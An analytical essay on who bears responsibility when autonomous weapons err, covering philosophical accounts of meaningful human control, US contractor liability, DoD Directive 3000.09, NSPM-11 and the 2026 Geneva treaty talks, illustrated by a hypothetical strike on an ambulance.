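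Sparrow concedes that, in the short to medium term, requiring an operator to approve every attack would avoid the problem of assigning responsibility. But he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles get faster. He also doubts that approval always settles who is responsible, since a pilot who fires because an AI wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile has relied on a decision that someone or something else made.

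### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions meant to prevent a responsibility gap, neither of which includes an override.

The tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the commander would not attack a truck full of wounded soldiers, the weapon should not attack it either. A weapon can fail this condition even if it is right most of the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies and did it well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons that a weapon tracks can be those of designers or lawmakers, so it need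 not respond to its operator in every situation.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the weapon can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. This person need not be able to act at the moment of the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink before driving.

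A weapon without an override could meet both conditions. For example, a munition might search for warship radars for ten minutes, respond only to the signals that matter to the commander, and stop on time. The commander would know the target profile, the weapon's record and the conditions at sea, and would expect to be held responsible for the strike.

If an operator fires whenever a light comes on, and the light comes on for any large vehicle, the system is not tracking anyone's reasons for attacking. The operator doesn't know what the weapon is firing at, and if nobody else understands the system either, it also fails the tracing condition.

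Even a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control on this account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and it seems right, because that control is what makes the commander guilty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone must set a reasonable threshold for tracking, but they do not set one. On tracing, the legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that commanders keep sufficient control by following NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing is harder to achieve than this suggests. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess before each use, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, how likely an enemy is to take it over, and whether the staff could deactivate it at once. A busy general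 could follow the procedures without being able to judge much of this.

They also describe how a responsibility gap could open without bad intentions. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility, and nobody in this case does both.

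### Blame for the nearest person

Keeping an operator can make the allocation of blame less fair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Amid confusing alarms, one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover is treated as the pilot's failure.

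Something similar happened in 2018 after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

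Elish argues that operators in such cases get more of the blame than their share of control justifies, though she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and how the press and officials described them, so it does not show how often this happens or what courts decide. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its maker got the blame, partly because technicians had no way to see the fault and inquiries had run for months before the press took notice.

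The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for a Patriot officer. This may be a military example of an operator being blamed for a system's failure. An army also has an incentive to keep an operator on the loop because it can conveniently blame a failure on someone who "could have objected."

### When too many people are involved

Indirect control makes responsibility hard to assign, because engineers, testers, lawyers and officials each contribute a small part of the weapon's behaviour and can each blame the others. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this "the problem of many hands" and thinks it hid the responsibility of key individuals even in the Therac-25 case.

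Good records would help investigators see where a warning stopped being passed on, provided the army lets someone independent read them. A weapon can store what its sensors detected, what appeared on the operator's screen and when. Its developers can keep test results for each condition and note who approved each change. The advance control directives that Devitt proposes would also record the commander's instructions and reasons.

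Signatures go further, because they give a named person a reason to read the files beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that someone will be held responsible, and it is fairer than blaming an operator who never agreed to it. But a general who takes the blame for a fault that nobody could have found is still a crumple zone, just as the operator would be. A narrower signature seems better. The official would state which results they had read and which conditions they were certifying the weapon for, and could refuse to sign. An official who signed carelessly would then be to blame for their own carelessness.

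### What American weapons makers are liable for

Victims could also sue the manufacturer. In her Technology and Society article, Cummings objected that American weapons makers are "indemnified against accidents on the battlefield" and wrote that this policy is what should be banned, especially for autonomous weapons.

This is too sweeping as a description of current law on lawsuits. Makers' main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned because, his father alleged, the helicopter's escape hatch opened the wrong way. The Supreme Court protected makers from claims over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the maker warned the government of the dangers. The last condition helps trace responsibility, because makers have to disclose what could go wrong and officials who go ahead anyway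 cannot claim they did not know.

Some lower courts had blocked nearly all suits over contractors' work in combat under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in April 2026, by six votes to three, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked at the base. The majority held that contractors are protected only for what the government ordered or authorised. The dissenters thought such trials would put military decisions before state juries.

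The majority repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it. The manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. By analogy, a company might be open to a lawsuit if its contract specifies a munition's range but lets the company decide how to design the recognition software. If officials approved the exact target profile, the company would probably have a defence.

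*Hencely* concerned the supervision of a worker, so it is uncertain how much the decision would help victims of a weapon. In the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued companies that had helped build the Aegis system, alleging design defects. They lost, and the government remains immune from claims over its combat activities in wartime. *Hencely* also did not address indemnity in the strict sense, which is a promise to cover a company's losses.

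Congress could expand or limit contractors' liability. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...*, notes that Congress already shields contractors who test atomic weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors will probably reconsider their prices, so the Pentagon may pay part of the cost of liability. That could be worthwhile if liability makes companies test more carefully. Liability can also compensate families when nobody is guilty of a crime, because some civil claims require only that a party caused the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intent.

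### A strike on an ambulance

In a hypothetical case, a certified munition is searching for military trucks near a town at night. It labels an ambulance "military truck" and alerts its supervisor, who has eight seconds to call off the attack. The supervisor does not object, and the strike kills three people.

Testers had flown the munition past 5,000 civilian vehicles by day, with two errors, and past 100 at night, with four. The certificate gave the combined error rate of about 1 in 850, and the night rate of 1 in 25 was in an annex.

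| Person | What they knew | What they could have done | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They had trained the software mostly on daylight pictures | Made the munition circle until the supervisor answered | Allowed for the time a supervisor needs |
| Testers | The error rate at night | Put it on the first page | Made sure that the official noticed it |
| Lawyer | Only the combined rate | Cleared the weapon for daylight only | Asked for the results by condition |
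| Certifying official | Had the annex but did not read it | Restricted the certificate or refused to sign | Read the annex |
| Commander | That it was night and the town had a hospital | Waited for daylight or sent a drone to look first | Learned the weapon's limits before launch |
| Supervisor | The label and a blurred heat image that did not show the red cross | Objected, but without time to check | Objected if in doubt, and warned beforehand that eight seconds was too short |

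The supervisor is the easiest person to blame, because they had a button and did not press it. But if the link takes two seconds, they had six seconds for a review that took 12 in the earlier timing example. They could have objected to every target they could not check, and should have if the picture gave them any reason for doubt. If it gave them none, they had little power over this strike. They also had a duty, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assign to all operators, to check beforehand whether the system would let them do their job. Whether they could have checked depends on what the army told them.

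The official and the commander bear most of the blame. The official had the evidence and the power to prevent the munition from being used at night, but signed anyway. The commander could not have known the exact rate without the annex, but knew that ambulances would be in the area and should have asked how well the weapon recognised them in the dark. The testers are less to blame because they found and recorded the problem, though in a place where busy people would miss it.

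Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the company had hidden the night results from the Pentagon, it would be mainly to blame and would have trouble using the *Boyle* defence because it gave no warning. If the commander had read the annex and launched regardless, a prosecutor might consider criminal charges. If the supervisor had recognised the ambulance at once and let the strike go ahead, they would bear much of the guilt, however badly others had prepared the mission.

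Now suppose testers had run thousands of night trials without an error, everyone had read the results, and new equipment on the ambulance's roof, which nobody could have expected, caused the munition to misidentify it. Then perhaps nobody is to blame. The state could still investigate, compensate the families and ground the munition until engineers had corrected the software. If it kept launching the munition unchanged, the next such strike would be foreseeable, and the people who ordered it would be responsible.

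## How military and international rules combine the two forms

American officials certify weapons against Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. No international standard exists yet, but an expert group in Geneva agreed on the elements of one in September 2026. Both texts rely heavily on indirect control. Neither requires a person to approve each attack, and both leave room for interpretation on how much power an operator must keep to stop an attack.

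### The American standard of human judgement

Both versions of the directive require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They do not specify a level, or require anyone to exercise judgement after launch. A commander who sends a munition to hunt one type of radar in one valley for two hours could meet the standard without being able to contact the munition again.

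The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In their 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials defended it as flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

The Pentagon's directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without waiting for an operator, but the Pentagon sometimes describes its policy as stricter than that. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a defence official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning.

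The Department of Defense directive requires every autonomous weapon to have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's five ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Taken literally, this principle would rule out an AI-guided munition that nobody can contact after launch. It would probably not rule out a munition that matches radar signals using rules a programmer wrote by hand, even though that munition can't be recalled either.

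The glossary, however, counts weapons with an operator override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the drafters evidently expected some to have no override. Officials have not explained publicly how they reconcile the two passages.

### Testing without a pass mark

The testing duties apply to every weapon the directive covers. Testers must try each one in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must confirm that critical safety features still work. For weapons that need senior approval, the 2023 version also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming matters most when hundreds of identical drones share a flaw.

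These duties apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so on paper the Pentagon cannot avoid them by using its faster route for prototypes. In practice it may still do so, as its own testing staff feared. Their office has also lost testers, and the directive cannot replace them.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the undersecretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sensibly excludes avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. But without a fixed maximum, officials can accept 300 trials without a failure for one weapon and demand 3,000 for another.

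### Which weapons need senior approval

The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for research and engineering must also approve them before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding.

At the first review, they check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. They also check whether the design and planned use together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated that crews can exercise judgement with the finished weapon, and lawyers must have completed their legal review.

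Several kinds of weapon skip these two reviews.

| Weapon | Senior review under the 2023 text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | No | An operator selected the target |
| Drones sent after one particular formation of tanks | No | A particular formation counts as a target an operator selected |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank is a type of target, and the munition picks the tank |
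| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against urgent attacks by objects |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots at attacking drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel against objects |
| Sentry gun that chooses which soldiers to shoot | Yes | The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only materiel, meaning equipment |
| Automatic jammer used against enemy radars | No | It applies no lethal or physical force |

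The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, new in the 2023 version, is looser than the one for crewed ships and bases because it does not require the attack to be urgent or too large for people to handle. The original reason for exempting ships' guns, that a crew could die while someone deliberated, does not apply to an uncrewed boat. The targets must be equipment, but this can include equipment with people in it, such as a speedboat.

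An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review, and a documented reason why the exemption applies. One condition for exempting a supervised weapon is that its operator can intervene, so the directive lets direct control substitute for part of the indirect control.

The reviews also restrict how commanders can use an approved weapon. The weapon needs a new approval if changes to its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what the existing approval covers. A munition approved to search for warships at sea for ten minutes would presumably need another review before it could search for vehicles near a town for six hours. The directive sets no maximum area or time.

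Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules or whether they have rejected any dangerous designs. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### What an urgent waiver can remove

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not lift the Department of Defense requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version drops that restriction. It also lets any one of four officials request the waiver, whereas the 2012 version named three officials together.

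Even in urgent cases where senior approval is waived, the armed services must ensure that lawyers review any autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify. According to the full text of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, the waiver covers only the paragraph that requires senior approval and the section that lists what senior officials must check. It does not cover the separate paragraph on legal review, the testing duties or the requirement to design for human judgement.

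The drafters may have thought the old exception redundant for this reason. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition study and led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Still, the old wording was clearer, and an official under pressure is more likely to read the waiver clause alone than to compare it with a paragraph several pages earlier.

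A waiver does remove the check by people outside the service that wants the weapon. In the ambulance example, a certifying official could have read the annex and restricted the munition to daylight. Under a waiver, nobody at that level has to look for the annex. The clause also sets no expiry date for waivers, so a weapon rushed out for one battle could stay in use long after the emergency.

### The memorandum that ordered a new version

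On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. No updated text was publicly available as of December 5, 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it.

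The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The first three are matters of design and testing, since reliability and robustness concern how well a system performs, and steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability is closer to an override, because the memorandum defines it as requiring that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

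This definition sets no time limit on corrective action. It covers an operator who breaks off a dive, a headquarters that grounds the munition after its first wrong strike, and an engineer who sends out a software fix a week later. The 2023 directive is stricter about supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the update replaced that test with the memorandum's, the Pentagon could call a weapon controllable even when nobody could stop any of its attacks. Keeping both tests could strengthen direct control, because even weapons without a supervisor would need some form of monitoring.

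The memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, a sensitive subject after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This rule does not weaken a military operator's power to stop a weapon, but it prevents the supplier from acting as a further safeguard. Responsibility rests with commanders and agency heads. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz contrast this with oversight by external regulators.

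Critics worry more about the pace of deployment. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a hurried official could easily treat the senior review as one of those barriers. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result.

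The number of weapons to review is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, and wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Three officials can closely examine a few new weapons a year. If they had to review dozens of drones whose software changes every month, they would need a much larger staff or would have to review each one faster and less thoroughly.

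### What the Geneva text asks for

According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the expert group's previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. The chair had circulated a draft in July and a revised one on September 3, so the adopted wording may differ in places from the earlier drafts that delegations and the ICRC discussed.

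The central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines "judgement", the word American policy uses, with "control", the word that supporters of meaningful human control prefer. One paragraph of the July draft requires this judgement and control and lists four measures for putting it into practice.

The drafts also prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The December 2025 version from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, would also have states refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures.

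The rule about anticipating effects partly governs missions. It might allow the ten-minute search at sea but forbid the six-hour search near a town, even with the same munition. The drafts' limits on area and duration serve the same purpose.

A further paragraph requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) considers that this requirement and the rule about anticipating effects together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that reading, a state risks breaking the law if it fields a weapon that fails unpredictably, however good the weapon's average record is.

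| Text | Design and testing | Limits on use | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Realistic tests, legal review | Time and area that fit the commander's intentions; new approval for very different missions | Training and clear controls; power to intervene for supervised weapons |
| NSPM-11 | Reliable, robust and steerable AI | None stated | Ability to monitor and correct, with no time limit |
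| Geneva drafts | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects; limits on area and duration | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control |

### Whether control can be indirect

Delegations spent much of 2025 arguing over what "context-appropriate" means. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks, writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair asked delegations, among other questions, whether the phrase acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects a target.

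After the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said the references to judgement and control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript. The delegate added that the references create no legal standards beyond existing law.

This reading of the first point is hard to fault. A text that regulates weapons which select their own targets, instead of banning them all, must allow people to control some attacks in advance. But rejecting constant control does not settle whether someone must be able to step in when a bus pulls up beside the radar, so a state could agree with all of Turkey's statement and still require that ability.

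The second point is more contentious. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had earlier moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. This makes it easier to argue that the duty is new, in which case a state could break it by fielding a weapon with too little human control, even if no attack had yet gone wrong. If the duty only restates existing law, a state could argue that a reliable weapon under tight limits already complies.

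### The November 2026 mandate

Most governments wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons complete a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention that binds the states that join it.

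The parties decide by consensus, so 163 votes were not enough to adopt the proposal. The review conference ended on November 21 by giving the expert group two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report, which quotes that wording and attributes the outcome to Russian objections. JURIST blamed both Russia and the United States.

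News reports differed on whether this was a failure. The Guardian reported that the treaty talks had collapsed, while the AFP story in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), described states as opening a path to an agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because states will now draft an instrument rather than just its elements, but the countries that wanted a binding treaty did not get a commitment to one. The convention's last new protocol dates from 2003, so its record gives little reason to expect a binding treaty soon.

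### What governments and the ICRC want

The dispute over a treaty is separate from the dispute over direct and indirect control. The United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines to a treaty. But American policy sets detailed testing and approval requirements for its own forces, and American delegates object to a strict control requirement mainly on the grounds that automation can sometimes carry out people's intentions better than manual control.

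In its papers for the talks, Russia has accepted that people should keep control over these weapons, including by being able to deactivate them. But it wants each state to choose the methods, and it does not regard direct control as the only method. This position permits almost any combination of design, limits and operators, and gives other states little basis for objecting.

China has attached more weight to the ability to stop a weapon, at least in its definition. Its 2018 position paper described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics: lethality, the absence of human involvement throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, as the paper suggests, a working stop button would take it outside the category. A ban on that category would not affect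 Weapon B, even if its operator had only half a second to press the button.

European governments also hold different views of control. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that led the push for a treaty within a year, and Norway called for "prohibitions and regulations". But the Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. A government can want a binding treaty and still accept indirect control under it.

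The ICRC also wants a binding treaty, and its two main additions concern targets. In its comments on the draft elements, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting all others to objects that are military by nature. Under these rules, a munition could attack warships or tanks, but not a civilian bus carrying troops. A sentry gun that shoots soldiers would be unlawful even if an attentive operator could veto every shot, whereas the American directive would only require senior officials to approve the weapon.

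These proposals make the operator's job easier. If a weapon may attack only tanks and warships, nobody has to judge in seconds whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. Other limits are still needed, because a tank can be next to a school and its crew can surrender.

### Vague or exact wording

American officials' case for a flexible standard is strongest when the weapons differ greatly. Suppose a treaty required an operator to be able to stop every attack until two seconds before impact. The rule would outlaw the CAPTOR mine, which lay far from any civilian, and the skeets of the CBU-105, which choose their targets within seconds. But it would allow a munition whose operator watches 20 attacks at once and has no time to check most of them. Any exact rule about the operator will wrongly ban or allow some weapons, and new technology will create more such cases.

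Flexible wording also makes agreement possible. The expert group could adopt "context-appropriate" by consensus partly because Turkey, Norway and the United States can each interpret it in their own way. But if a state fielded a Weapon B with a half-second veto and called this appropriate to the context, other governments would have trouble showing that it had broken a rule.

Supporters of exact wording want to avoid that argument. The ICRC's limits on targets are easier to apply than a standard of judgement because, before anyone launches the weapon, a lawyer can ask whether its target profile includes people. Verification would still be difficult, since a state can keep its software secret and an update could quickly add people to the profile.

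The American directive suggests a partial way around the problem. Its standard of judgement is vague, but it specifies fairly exactly who must approve a weapon, at what stage and after which checks. A treaty could similarly let states decide what is appropriate but require them to record the weapon's failure rate under different conditions, the time an operator has to intervene and the name of the official who accepted both. Officials would then have to defend a specific decision if an attack went wrong. But such records would restrain a government only if someone independent could read them, and the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, even in general terms.
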